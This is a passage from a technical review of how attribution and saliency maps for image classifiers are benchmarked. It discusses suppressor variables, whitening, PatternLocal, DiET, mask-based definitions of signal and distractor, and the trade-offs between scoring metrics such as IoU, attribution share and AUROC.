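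Oliveira and colleagues note that brain tissue outside the lesions could act as a suppressor, because it may help a network infer what the tissue under a lesion would look like. They did not test whether their networks use it this way, and their benchmark has no version with an uncorrelated background for comparison. A low score on this benchmark therefore can't be attributed to suppressors.

They first trained VGG-16 either to classify ordinary photographs or to tell men's brain scans from women's, and then to classify the lesions. The networks were more than 90% accurate, except those with the least retraining on the lesions. Seven attribution methods gave very different results, even for the same network. A single method's maps also ranged from very good to very poor, even though the 2,371 test images included only those that every network had classified correctly. A method with a good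 average score can therefore still produce a poor map for an individual patient.

Networks first trained on photographs were more accurate than those first trained on brain scans. But among networks of similar accuracy, those first trained on brain scans had maps that matched the lesions better. Oliveira and colleagues suggest that what a network has learned about cats and dogs can interfere with maps of brain scans. DeConvNet's maps often showed a regular grid over the brain when the network had first been trained on photographs.

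The mask covers every lesion in a slice, but one clear lesion is enough to determine the label because all the lesions in a slice are of the same kind. Many maps highlighted only some of the lesions, which the benchmark counts as an error. If a network uses only one of four equal lesions, a correct map could have a precision of 0.25.

### Removing the correlations before training

If correlated noise causes the problem, one remedy is to remove the correlations before training. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tried this on the 8 by 8 version of XAI-TRIS in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*. Whitening replaces each pixel with a mixture of pixels so that the new values are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. They tested four whitening transforms and a related technique, partial regression, retrained the models on the new data, and made saliency maps with sixteen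 methods.

Three of the transforms raised the average top-n precision on smoothed noise nearly to its level on white noise. But the improvement was not consistent across attribution methods, and the paper concludes that whitening offers no fundamental protection against suppressors.

The two-pixel case shows the problem. With x₁ = s + 2r and x₂ = r, a transform called sphering, one of the three that did well, gives

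z₁ = 0.71(x₁ − x₂) = 0.71(s + r)

z₂ = 0.71(3x₂ − x₁) = 0.71(r − s)

The new values are uncorrelated, but the transform has mixed some of the signal into the suppressor, so both values now contain the label and neither is a suppressor. The best model is 0.71(z₁ − z₂), which relies on them equally. A map of this model should highlight both positions, and displaying it over the original image would suggest that x₂ is informative.

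The mixing may do less harm on images. Smoothed noise is most strongly correlated over short distances, so a whitened pixel probably takes most of its value from nearby pixels, and the highlighted region stays close to the shape.

Partial regression replaces each pixel with the part of it that the other pixels can't predict. In the two-pixel case, this turns the first pixel into x₁ − 2x₂ = s, so the model no longer needs the second. It is the only one of the five techniques that solves this case, but it was among the least effective on the 64-pixel images. With many pixels, the unpredictable part of each one depends on a combination of all the others, and the guarantee from the two-pixel case no longer holds.

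### PatternLocal

A different approach is to leave the data alone and correct the map. Two papers from 2025 extend the covariance pattern beyond linear models. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, adapt it to models that add up a separate curve for each feature. PatternLocal, from Gjølbye and colleagues, applies to any model, and it corrects the map of one image at a time:

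1. Describe the image with a set of features, which can be its pixels or a smaller number of patches.
2. Fit a linear model to the network's behaviour near the image, as LIME does.
3. Describe the training images with the same features, and give more weight to those that resemble the image.
4. Calculate the linear model's output for each training image.
5. Score each feature by how it varies with that output.

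In the standard version, the score of feature j is

aⱼ = Cov(hⱼ, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

where hⱼ is the feature's value, ỹ is the linear model's output, and the covariance and variance use the weights from step 3. The constant λ keeps the scores stable when few training images are similar. The method uses the linear model's output instead of the true label because the label would explain the task and not the network.

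Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate the method with three features:

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

The label is 1 if s₁ and s₂ have the same sign and −1 otherwise, so x₃ is a suppressor. The best model is based on (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. At a point where s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1, its gradient is proportional to [−1, 1, 2], and the suppressor gets the largest score. The linear model's output is then

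−x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ = −s₁ + s₂

The distractor cancels out, so x₃ has zero covariance with the output. If s₁, s₂ and d each have variance 1, PatternLocal's scores are proportional to [−1, 1, 0].

Gjølbye and colleagues present this result as true for any weighting that depends only on distance from the image, but they use the covariances of the full data set. Weighting nearby examples more heavily changes those covariances, because the distractor can't vary as freely among examples with similar values of x₁ and x₂. With a bell-shaped weighting whose standard deviation is 1, the scores become proportional to [−1, 1, 1], and the suppressor gets as much importance as the other features. If the neighbourhood is very narrow, PatternLocal returns the linear model's weights. The neighbourhood must therefore be wide enough to show how the distractor affects several features at once, but narrow enough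 for a linear model to describe the network. In Gjølbye and colleagues' own simulation, the suppressor's importance was close to zero.

### How well PatternLocal works

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on three of the four XAI-TRIS tasks, leaving out the multiplicative one. With a fully connected network that was at least 90% accurate, it clearly beat the other methods in the XOR and moving-shape tasks, except when the shape moved over smoothed noise. There it beat the other attribution methods but did no better than the edge filters, and sometimes did worse.

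The results on the artificial lesions are less favourable. The researchers shrank the scans to 128 by 128 pixels, trained a convolutional network, and divided each scan into patches for LIME and PatternLocal. They scored each map twice, first using the whole map and then using only the parts with importance above 0.9 of the maximum. In the table, distance is the earth mover's distance as a fraction of the longest distance in the image, so lower is better. Attribution share is one minus the error they report.

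| Method | Distance, whole map | Attribution share, whole map | Distance, above 0.9 | Attribution share, above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 3% | 0.102 | 17% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 3% | 0.196 | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 11% | 0.166 | 46% |
| Plain gradient | 0.124 | 7% | 0.171 | 20% |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 4% | 0.185 | 0% |
| Sobel filter (another edge detector) | 0.137 | 5% | 0.276 | 0% |

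On whole maps, PatternLocal did worse than every method except LIME. Above the cut-off, it had the smallest distance, but Integrated Gradients placed a much larger share of its importance on the lesions. Integrated Gradients was much less consistent, with a standard deviation of 43 percentage points against 6 for PatternLocal. On the lesions, PatternLocal outperformed the other methods only on the distance score and only above the cut-off, although Gjølbye and colleagues conclude that it consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks.

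They suspect that whole maps score poorly because patches spread some importance over large areas that a reader would ignore. Patches also limit precision, since a lesion that crosses the border between two patches can't be outlined exactly. Above the cut-off, PatternLocal highlighted an average of 2.5 patches per scan and LIME 4.5.

The way they chose each method's settings may have favoured PatternLocal. They tried 200 combinations on a separate set of images and kept the one whose maps were closest to the true masks. PatternLocal had four settings to adjust, LIME had one and the plain gradient had none. Ordinary photographs have no such masks, so a user would have to choose the neighbourhood width some other way, and the three-feature example shows how much the result depends on that width.

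PatternLocal also needs training images that resemble the one being explained, with corresponding content in the same place. This requirement is reasonable for brain scans, which follow a standard view. In holiday photographs, the same patch could contain a face in one picture and sky in the next, so its covariance with the output would mean little. Gjølbye and colleagues apply the method to recordings of brain activity from people imagining movements, and report physiologically plausible maps. These recordings have no mask to score the maps against, so a plausible map could still be wrong.

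A map that correctly gives the suppressor zero still leaves out part of how the model works. *cc-Shapley* (2026) relates suppression to collider bias, in which two unrelated causes become associated once we know their common effect. In the two-pixel case, the label and the distractor both affect x₁, so x₂ becomes informative about the label only in combination with x₁. The paper stresses that such combinations are vital to a model's performance. A map that highlights the suppressor is ambiguous, however. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that attribution alone can't show whether a model uses a watermark to cancel noise or as a shortcut to the label.

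## Can realistic images be split into signal and distractor?

The benchmarks with suppressors add signal and noise together, so one pixel can contain both. In a photograph, objects hide what is behind them, so a pixel might show a cow or the field behind it, but not both. This suggests a simpler split, in which a mask assigns each pixel entirely to the signal or the distractor.

### A definition based on masks

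*Discriminative Feature Attributions* defines the split for a labelled data set. Let x be an image, y its label, and m a mask that is 1 for signal pixels and 0 for the rest. Multiplying pixel by pixel, written ⊙, blacks out everything where the mask is 0. The mask has to meet three conditions:

1. The signal pixels predict the label as well as the whole image does: p(y | x ⊙ m) = p(y | x).
2. The other pixels contain no information about the label: p(y | x ⊙ (1 − m)) = p(y).
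3. No smaller mask meets the first two conditions.

In photographs of cows and camels, the animal is signal and the sky is distractor. If the camels tend to stand on sand and the cows on grass, the ground is signal too. Signal is defined by the data, so a particular network may ignore part of it.

A mask that covers the whole image always meets the first two conditions, and sometimes no smaller one does. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) gives the example of a data set that mixes natural photographs with pictures of deep space. Any patch of background then helps to predict the label, so there is no distractor. *Verifiable Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023), an early version of *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, concludes that no feature attribution is applicable when the entire image is signal. That goes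 too far, because a map could still be right or wrong about which pixels a network uses, although a signal mask would be useless for scoring it.

Srinivas and colleagues use a shorter definition, which requires only that the distractor be independent of the label and the signal mask be as small as possible. The two definitions can disagree, as some two-pixel examples show:

| The pixels | Signal, shorter definition | Signal, full definition |
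|---|---|---|
| x₁ contains the label and noise, x₂ only the noise | x₁ | both |
| the label depends on whether the pixels match | either one | both |
| each pixel contains the label | both | both |

In the top row, x₂ is a suppressor. The full definition counts it as signal because x₁ and x₂ together predict the label better than x₁ alone. A map that highlights a suppressor would therefore match this mask but fail on the benchmarks from Haufe's group.

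The shorter definition excludes the suppressor from the signal, but this undermines a theorem based on that definition. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the gradient of the best possible classifier is zero on the distractor. Their proof assumes that the distractor pixels contribute the same gradient for every class, but this does not follow from the pixels being independent of the label. The best classifier for the top row subtracts x₂, so its gradient with respect to x₂ is not zero.

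Blacking out a region leaves a hole whose shape can reveal the label. If we cut a handwritten 7 out of a coloured background along its outline, the hole is shaped like a 7, and the second condition fails. A square hole around the digit would avoid this. The early version of the definition also rules out such outlines, because it requires the mask to be independent of the label.

### The replacement distribution

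To test whether a network ignores the distractor, we have to put something in its place. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* looks for the smallest mask that keeps the network's output f nearly constant when random content q replaces everything outside it:

E‖f(m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ q) − f(x)‖₁ ≤ ε

The left side is the average change in the output, summed over the classes, and ε is the largest change allowed. The content q is drawn from a replacement distribution Q, which does not depend on the image or the label. Painting the pixels in the data set's average colour is the special case in which Q always gives that colour.

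Suppose a network recognises camels by the hump and the sand. Painting the sky grey should make no difference, but the network was never trained on such pictures, so its output may change. The smallest mask that preserves the output will then include some sky. A badly chosen Q therefore makes the mask too large, and for a fragile network there may be no good Q.

The paper's solution is to choose Q first and then look for networks that suit it. It calls a network Q-robust if Q leads to smaller masks than any other replacement distribution would. For such a network, the smallest mask is the true signal mask if two more assumptions hold. First, the network must be the best possible classifier, since one that misses part of the signal would produce a mask without that part. Second, the signal must not be redundant. If two watermarks each reveal the label, the definition puts both in the signal,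 but the network's output can stay the same when either one is removed.

### Distractor erasure tuning

Real networks are rarely Q-robust, so the paper introduces distractor erasure tuning (DiET), which retrains a network to tolerate the loss of distractor pixels. Nobody knows in advance which pixels those are, so the method learns the masks at the same time:

1. Copy the trained network, and give each image a mask that covers all of it.
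2. With the copy fixed, adjust the masks to minimise their size plus the change in output that the replacement causes.
3. Round the masks to 0 or 1, keeping fewer pixels each time.
4. With the masks fixed, retrain the copy so that its output is the same with and without the replacement, and close to the original network's output.
5. Return to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

During training, the whole region is replaced with a single colour, drawn at random from around the data set's average. The masks consist of square blocks, which are easier to read than scattered pixels. Blocks 8 pixels wide did best in deletion tests, while larger ones hid informative pixels.

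Learning a separate mask for every image is slow. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes using a second network to predict the mask almost instantly, but someone then has to verify that network too.

### How well the masks match

Bhalla and colleagues tested DiET on three data sets, using ResNet-18, a convolutional network. They calculated IoU for the two with known masks.

In Hard MNIST, a large handwritten digit sits at a random place on a coloured background, along with smaller digits and patches of noise. The large digit determines the label, and its pixels are the signal. The researchers know which pixels these are because they made the images. They report no test of whether the smaller digits influence the network.

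The second data set consists of chest X-rays labelled as normal or pneumonia. The researchers added a small, barely visible patch of noise to every normal X-ray and treated the patch as the signal. When they put the patch on the pneumonia X-rays instead, the network's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. So the network classifies the X-rays by the patch, even when the lungs indicate the opposite label.

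However, this mask does not fit the paper's definition, because the lungs also contain information about pneumonia and so violate the second condition if we count them as distractor. The patch is the correct mask only because the reversal test shows that this network relies on it. The pneumonia X-rays in the ordinary data have no patch, so the score is meaningful only for the normal X-rays.

The third data set, CelebA, contains photographs of faces labelled by hair colour. The researchers made glasses more common among people with dark hair, but the photographs may contain other, unknown cues, so there is no true mask.

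With n equal to the size of the true mask, these are the average IoUs:

| Method | Hard MNIST | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| DiET | 0.461 | 0.821 |
| B-cos network | 0.465 | – |
| FullGrad | 0.389 | 0.528 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.295 | 0.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.252 | 0.045 |
| Plain gradient | 0.117 | 0.017 |
| SHAP | 0.036 | 0.016 |

FullGrad combines the gradient at the input with gradients from inside the network. A B-cos network is structured to be interpretable, but the researchers could not train one successfully on the X-rays.

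DiET's score corresponds to a top-n precision of about 0.90 on the X-rays and about 0.63 on Hard MNIST. The Hard MNIST figure is below the usual pass mark and no better than the B-cos network's. The square blocks may partly explain this low score, since they can't follow the thin strokes of a digit. Grad-CAM missed the patch completely, which the researchers attribute to its tendency to highlight the centre of the image.

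DiET changes both the network and the way of making the map, which weakens the comparison. Running FullGrad or Grad-CAM on the tuned copy of the network would show how much of the improvement comes from each change.

In another test, the researchers trained the original networks to have misleading gradients that point to the top left corner of every image, without losing accuracy. On the X-rays, FullGrad's IoU fell from 0.528 to 0.004, while DiET's fell only to 0.631. The gradient maps no longer showed which pixels determined the label, although they still correctly showed which small changes would affect the output.

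### Checking a mask without knowing the answer

Tuning is also meant to solve the usual problem with deletion tests, that the altered image may itself confuse the network. Anyone can then check a mask on a new photograph by replacing everything outside the mask and seeing whether the prediction stays the same.

To test the tuning, Bhalla and colleagues replaced the true distractor and measured how much the output changed. On Hard MNIST, the change was 0.107 for the original network and 0.027 for the tuned copy. On the X-rays, it was 0.0032 and 0.0009. The tuned copy was more stable on both datasets, but the original network was already so stable on the X-rays that its masks would have been nearly as easy to check.

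The check shows only that the pixels inside the mask are enough for the prediction. A mask of the whole image would pass, so the mask's size also matters, and some of the pixels inside may be unnecessary. The researchers therefore also tested removing the highest-ranked pixels. On CelebA, accuracy was 96% after they removed the 80% of pixels that DiET ranked lowest, but 34% after they removed the 80% it ranked highest, which is about the level of guessing among three hair colours.

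The copy failed to predict hair colour from the pixels outside the signal, but it had learned to ignore those pixels, and another network might succeed. The result therefore does not establish the paper's conclusion that these pixels contain no information about the label.

### Is it still the same network?

DiET explains a copy that differs from the original network, so a user who wants to understand the original could object. The paper responds that the two networks nearly always give the same answer. On ordinary images, they agreed 99.6% of the time for Hard MNIST, 100% for the X-rays and 99.5% for CelebA. With the distractor replaced, the copy still agreed with the original at least 97.5% of the time.

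But networks can give the same label while relying on different pixels, like the two networks that detect a baseball bat, one from the bat and the other from the hitter and glove. The paper's results show that the copy differs from the original on less familiar images. With heavy random noise added to Hard MNIST, the copy was right 61% of the time and the original 18%.

The difference is partly deliberate. If the original responds to the small digits, but not strongly enough to change its answers on ordinary images, tuning can remove that sensitivity, and the mask will not reveal a weakness that the original still has. The reply is adequate for someone willing to use the copy in place of the original, because the masks then explain the network in use, but they are only indirect evidence for someone auditing a network already in use.

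Learning the masks and the network together creates another risk. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows that when one model selects pixels and another learns to predict from the selection, the selection can become a code for the prediction. For example, showing the top left corner could mean "cow" and showing the top right "camel", whatever those corners contain. DiET's copy could in principle learn to read such a code from the shape of the masks. On the X-rays, the high IoU is good evidence that it did not, since a code would not need to match the patch, but there is no such evidence for ordinary photographs.

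### Several digits, one of which counts

Another way to get a known mask is to put several meaningful objects in an image and let only one determine the label. Zhmoginov, Fischer and Sandler (2019), in *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery*, place two or four handwritten digits in a 56-by-56-pixel image. Only the smallest digit, which is 18 pixels wide in the two-digit images and 14 in the four-digit ones, determines the label.

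The larger digits are a stronger distractor than TextBox's letter, because a network that learns to recognize the small digit could also recognize the large ones. If the larger digits are random, they contain no information about the label, so a network that relied on them would be right about one time in ten.

Zhmoginov and colleagues train one network to choose a mask and another to classify what remains visible. The masked image should contain as little information as possible about the original image, but as much as possible about the label. The masks usually hid everything except the area around the small digit, although a few let through parts of a larger one. Accuracy reached about 95% with two digits and 90% with four. The researchers judged the masks by eye and did not report IoU.

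This design gives unusually firm knowledge about the classifier, which can't use pixels it never receives. But the masking network receives the whole image, and the design doesn't show which parts it uses. It might, for instance, locate the small digit from the positions of the large ones.

The masking network can also encode the label in its choice of which regions to show. In another experiment, each image contained a digit from 0 to 4 and four solid rectangles. The masks often showed certain rectangles and none of the digit, but the classifier still reached 99% accuracy by inferring the label from which rectangles were visible. When the researchers uncovered extra areas at random, accuracy fell to about 33% for some digits. When they instead trained with random uncovering from the start, the masks mostly showed the digit, and average accuracy stayed above 93% for every digit.

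Photographs of house numbers produced a different problem. The task was to count the digits, and some masks hid the digits and showed the area around them. The amount of the image hidden was enough to guess the count correctly 59% of the time, only 3 percentage points less often than the trained classifier. The overlap between the area shown and the digits would be close to zero, even though the size of the hidden area reveals how long the number is.

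A distractor can influence a network without being informative, even in a simple image. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) pairs each digit with an uninformative "null" block. The gradient maps of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks when the digit could be in either place, but only the digit when it was always at the top. A network that must detect the digit in either place may well remain sensitive to both, so a map that highlights the null block is not necessarily wrong.

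Srinivas and colleagues test this sensitivity directly by placing a letter A above or below a digit and adding noise to one or the other. An ordinary network's output was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and adversarial training made the difference much larger. This test doesn't need a saliency map, so it can help establish whether the digit is the right mask for a particular network.

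### Photographs with hand-drawn outlines

The most realistic option is to ask people to outline the objects in photographs. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) did this for RIVAL10, a set of 26,484 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, such as ships, birds and dogs. Each photograph has a mask of the whole object and a mask of each attribute present, from a list of 18 that includes wings, wheels and floppy ears.

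Hand-drawn masks are imprecise. To qualify, workers had to outline at least five attributes with an average IoU of 0.7 against reference masks. In spot checks during the main work, the average was 0.745. Two masks of equal size with an IoU of 0.745 share about 85% of their pixels. A small difference in IoU between two saliency maps could therefore be due to errors in the hand-drawn outline.

More importantly, the outlines mark only the object, but the background can also predict the label. Ships are usually on water and birds often sit on twigs, so the water and twigs belong to the signal under the three-condition definition. Hand-drawn outlines therefore separate signal from distractor less reliably than the multi-digit images do.

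Moayeri and colleagues measured how much networks depend on each region by adding noise to the object or to the background. They call their score relative foreground sensitivity:

(a_b − a_f) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā))

Here a_b is the accuracy with a noisy background, a_f is the accuracy with a noisy object, and ā is their average. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive score means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background. For example, if a_b is 0.8 and a_f is 0.6, the score is 0.2/0.6 = 0.33.

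On average, noise on the object did more damage than noise in the background, but for ships, background noise did more damage to many networks. Adversarially trained convolutional networks depended on the background more than ordinary ones. This seems to contradict the digit experiments, in which adversarial training made networks less sensitive to the distractor. The likely reason for the difference is that the letter A contains no information about the digit, whereas water helps identify a ship.

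Moayeri and colleagues also made Grad-CAM maps, cut them at half of the maximum score, and calculated their IoU with the object. The averages were similar for networks that differed greatly in their dependence on the background. A reader who looked only at the IoU would not have noticed the difference between the networks. (The formula for IoU in the paper's appendix forgets to subtract the overlap from the denominator, which would limit every score to 0.5. It is probably a misprint, because the paper reports some average IoUs above 0.5.)

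Medical scans have similar masks, drawn around diseased tissue. *ACAT* (2023) scores maps for 50 lung scans, selecting as many top pixels as there are in the mask, and reports IoUs from 0.500 for Grad-CAM to 0.520 for its own method. It also reports Dice coefficients, which are the same as top-n precision when the two masks are of equal size. On a single scan, an IoU of 0.520 would mean a Dice coefficient of 0.68, but the reported average is 0.537. Both figures could be explained if each score averages the result for the diseased region with the result for the rest of the scan, where almost any map scores close to 1. The overlap with the disease itself would then be only a few per cent.

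Software can now draw the outlines as well. *Towards Interpretable Visual Decoding with Attention to Brain Representations* (2025) uses Segment Anything 3, a program that outlines objects, and calls the resulting masks "pseudo-ground-truth". Such masks are easy to produce, but they don't show which regions a network uses.

Some studies mark suspicious context instead of the object. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) takes such regions from Salient ImageNet, a collection of photographs with marked features, and treats them as distractors. In a photograph of a stove, Shapley values give the fire a total score of 3.60. The paper's alternative is the least core, which divides the credit so that no group of patches gets much less than it would get alone. It gives the fire 0.85. But fires and stoves often occur together, so the fire may be signal under the definition with three conditions. The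 lower score is an improvement only if the network makes little use of the fire.

Marked regions can also be used to train the network. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) trains networks to ignore regions that people have marked as irrelevant, which should make the remaining pixels a better guide to what the network uses. On handwritten digits with a decoy, an ordinary network was 1.5 times as sensitive to the marked region as to the rest of the image, and the best of the new methods reduced this ratio to 0.32. On photographs of skin lesions, ordinary training gave a ratio of 0.93 and no method got it below 0.84, so the networks were still almost as sensitive to the marked regions as to the rest of the image.

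## What does the threshold discard, and do other scores recover it?

A top-n set records which pixels of a map ranked highest, but not how much higher they scored than the rest. Kim and colleagues use an invented map to show what this can hide. Each pixel of the relevant object scores 1, each pixel of an irrelevant object scores 0.8, and each background pixel scores 0.001. The relevant object has 247 pixels, so n is 247.

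Every pixel of the relevant object outranks every pixel of the irrelevant one, so the top 247 pixels are exactly those of the relevant object. The signal IoU is 1 and the distractor IoU is 0, although both objects look bright in the heatmap.

The attribution shares are 0.75 for the relevant object and 0.24 for the irrelevant one. These figures fit a 64 by 64 image in which the irrelevant object has 100 pixels:

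| Region | Pixels | Score per pixel | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant object | 247 | 1 | 247 | 0.75 |
| Irrelevant object | 100 | 0.8 | 80 | 0.24 |
| Background | 3,749 | 0.001 | 3.7 | 0.01 |

If the irrelevant object scored 0.002 instead of 0.8, it would be practically invisible, and the relevant object's share would rise to 0.98, but both IoUs would stay the same. If the irrelevant object scored 1.01, it would take 100 of the 247 places. The signal IoU would then drop to 0.42 and the distractor IoU would rise to 0.40, the highest value possible here, while the shares would only move to 0.70 and 0.29. IoU stays the same under large score changes that preserve the order of the pixels, but shifts sharply when a small change reverses that order.

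### How much the cut-off matters in practice

The invented map's perfect score also depends on n. With n = 100, its signal IoU is 0.40. With n = 347, the irrelevant object enters the top-n set, so the signal IoU is 0.71 and the distractor IoU is 0.29. Kim and colleagues find that the signal IoU of a real Integrated Gradients map is similarly sensitive to n in an image where the letter is the signal and the larger box is the distractor.

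Changing the cut-off can have a large effect when it is a score instead of a rank. On Aksoy's photographs of skin lesions, the IoU of ordinary Integrated Gradients fell from 0.090 at a cut-off of 0.3 to 0.020 at 0.7. Aksoy says such swings change rankings "by over 200 percentage points", but that figure compares IoU scores, not ranks. Integrated Gradients had the largest swing and came last of the seven methods at all three cut-offs tested.

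Aksoy's area under the IoU curve removes the need to choose a cut-off, but lesion size still affects the result. Across all lesions, Grad-CAM scored higher than Blur IG, a variant of Integrated Gradients (0.115 against 0.098), but on small lesions it scored less than half as high (0.046 against 0.096).

The discarded values also matter to the results on TextBox. When Kim and colleagues grouped the images by number of objects, IoU hardly differed between the groups, but the attribution shares did. In images with more objects, the methods gave less importance to the relevant objects and more to the irrelevant ones. Under the complex rules, the share on irrelevant objects rose further and came close to 0.5 for some methods, while the distractor IoU stayed low. Part of this difference arises because some distractors are small, but a reader who looked only at the IoU would still miss the methods'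 failure.

The two scores can also lead to different conclusions. Kim and colleagues use 0.5 as the pass mark for both. Under the complex rules, no method reached an average signal IoU of 0.5, but Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT (which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a baseline image) narrowly reached an average share of 0.5. The pass marks are not equivalent, because an IoU of 0.5 requires two thirds of the top pixels to be on the signal, while a share of 0.5 requires half of the importance to be there. A share above 0.5 guarantees that the signal gets more importance than the distractor, since the shares of separate regions can't add up to more than 1.

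### Four other scores

In the formulas below, sᵢ is the importance of pixel i, with negative values already removed or made positive. The image has N pixels, and the signal mask S contains m of them.

**Attribution share** is the importance inside the mask divided by the total:

share = Σ_{i in S} sᵢ / Σ_{all i} sᵢ

Kim and colleagues call the share of importance inside the mask "attribution focus level", Arras and colleagues call it "relevance mass accuracy", and Clark and colleagues call it "importance mass accuracy". Some papers instead report the share outside the mask, which *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) calls the "false positive attribution rate". Importance outside the mask lowers the share inside by the same amount wherever it falls.

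**Earth mover's distance** treats the map as a pile of earth and measures the work needed to reshape it into the mask. First, we scale the map and the mask so that each adds up to 1. If tᵢⱼ is the amount moved from pixel i to pixel j, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, then

distance = the smallest possible Σ tᵢⱼdᵢⱼ

Clark and colleagues divide this by the longest distance in the image and subtract the result from 1, so a perfect map scores 1. The further misplaced importance is from the signal, the more it lowers the score.

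**AUROC**, the chance that a random signal pixel outranks a random pixel from elsewhere, is

AUROC = (wins + ½ × ties) / (m(N − m))

where the wins and ties come from comparing every signal pixel with every other pixel. It uses the whole ranking but ignores the sizes of the scores.

**Precision at 90% specificity** also uses a cut-off, but chooses it differently. Wilming and colleagues lower the cut-off as far as they can while keeping at least 90% of the non-signal pixels below it. If h signal pixels and f other pixels are at or above the cut-off, then

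precision = h / (h + f)

The aim is to penalise importance in the wrong place much more than gaps in the signal.

### Four maps compared

Suppose that the signal is a 10 by 10 box in a 64 by 64 image. The distractor is a box of the same size, 30 pixels to the right. Four maps mark different pixels and give everything else a score of zero:

- The full map gives every signal pixel a score of 1.
- The half map gives a score of 1 to the left half of the signal.
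- The outline map gives a score of 1 to the ring of 44 pixels just outside the signal.
- The double map gives the signal a score of 1 and the distractor 0.8.

For IoU, n is 100, and ties are broken at random.

| Map | Signal IoU | Attribution share | Earth mover's score | AUROC | Precision at 90% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half | 0.34 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 1 |
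| Outline | 0.01 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Double | 1 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.50 |

The half map is correct if the network uses only the left half of the signal. It gets the maximum score on attribution share and precision at 90% specificity, and only slightly less on the earth mover's score. It scores much lower on IoU and AUROC, and its top-n precision would be about 0.5.

This matters for benchmarks that accept partial maps in principle. In their study of whitening, Clark and colleagues count an explanation as correct if it highlights any part of the tetrominoes and nothing else. But they score maps with top-n precision and earth mover's distance, and neither gives every such map a perfect score. They acknowledge this problem in XAI-TRIS and add attribution share because of it.

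### Near misses and partial maps

The earth mover's score is the same for the half map and the outline map, even though one marks only signal pixels and the other marks none, because the importance in both has to move an average of 2.5 pixels. A map that marked every other pixel of the signal would score better, because half of its importance would move one pixel and the rest would stay in place.

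Clark and colleagues made a similar comparison on an 8 by 8 image with tetrominoes one pixel thick. They used earth mover's distance to score the true mask and four "explanation strategies". The outline scored worst, and a subset of the signal did better. So whether a subset scores better than an outline depends on the shape of the signal and on which part of it the subset covers. They note that an edge detector produces something like the outline, their worst strategy, yet edge detectors beat many attribution methods in their experiments.

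Attribution share has the opposite weakness. The outline map's share is 0 because its ring lies just outside the signal. If the ring were one pixel further in, it would lie entirely within the signal and its share would be 1. Resizing a map or drawing a mask by hand can cause errors this small, so a low share doesn't show whether the importance was far from the signal or right beside it.

The earth mover's score does distinguish these cases, but its high values can mislead. In a 64 by 64 image, the longest distance is 89 pixels, so even an average error of 9 pixels gives a score of 0.90. A completely uniform map scores about 0.77 if the signal is in the centre. The same map has an attribution share of 0.02, the fraction of the image that the signal covers, so each score needs its own baseline.

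### What rankings leave out

The double map is the invented case from Kim and colleagues with a larger distractor. Like IoU, AUROC misses the distractor because every signal pixel still ranks above all the others. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016), a study of maps that predict where people look, finds more generally that AUROC mostly ignores false positives with low values.

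AUROC can also be close to 1 when the highest values in a map are all false positives, if they cover a small part of the image. Suppose the distractor in the double map scored 1.1 instead of 0.8. The top 100 pixels would all be on the distractor, so the signal IoU would be 0 and the distractor IoU would be 1. But the signal would still outrank the other 3,896 pixels, so AUROC would be 0.97.

Average precision is stricter, at 0.31 for the same map. It is the average of the precision at each signal pixel in the ranking. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) uses a version of it to score maps against object outlines without depending on a single cut-off. In Wilming and colleagues' experiments, replacing AUROC with average precision made little difference, but their images have only 64 pixels, so a few wrong pixels lower AUROC noticeably.

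Precision at 90% specificity detects the distractor in the table, but only because the rest of the map is blank. If we add noise too faint to see, so that no two background pixels tie, the cut-off drops until 399 non-signal pixels, a tenth of the total, are above it. The full map's precision then falls from 1 to 100/499 = 0.20. The double map also gets 0.20, because its 100 distractor pixels replace 100 of the background pixels among the 399.

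The noise also removes the score's tolerance for partial maps. About 5 of the 50 unmarked signal pixels exceed the cut-off by chance, so the half map's precision is 55/454 = 0.12. With f fixed at a tenth of the non-signal pixels, the score depends only on how many signal pixels exceed the cut-off, so gaps in the signal lower it. Wilming and colleagues wanted to discount such gaps, but the score does this only for maps that leave most of the image at exactly the same value. In their 8 by 8 images, at most six non-signal pixels can exceed the cut-off, so precision falls less.

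### What attribution share leaves out

Attribution share recovers most of what the threshold discards, but it is more sensitive to extreme values. If we add one background pixel with a score of 100 to the full map, the map's share falls from 1 to 0.5, while its IoU falls only to 0.98. Arras and colleagues found that share varied more from image to image than rank accuracy, which is their name for top-n precision, and they attribute this to a few extreme pixels. For Integrated Gradients, the standard deviation was 0.27 for the share and 0.18 for rank accuracy.

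In their results for objects larger than 1,000 pixels, the two scores differed widely. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM both had a rank accuracy of 0.55, but the gradient placed 82% of its importance on the object and Grad-CAM 29%. Grad-CAM's broad blobs put a lot of importance on pixels outside the object that fell below the cut-off.

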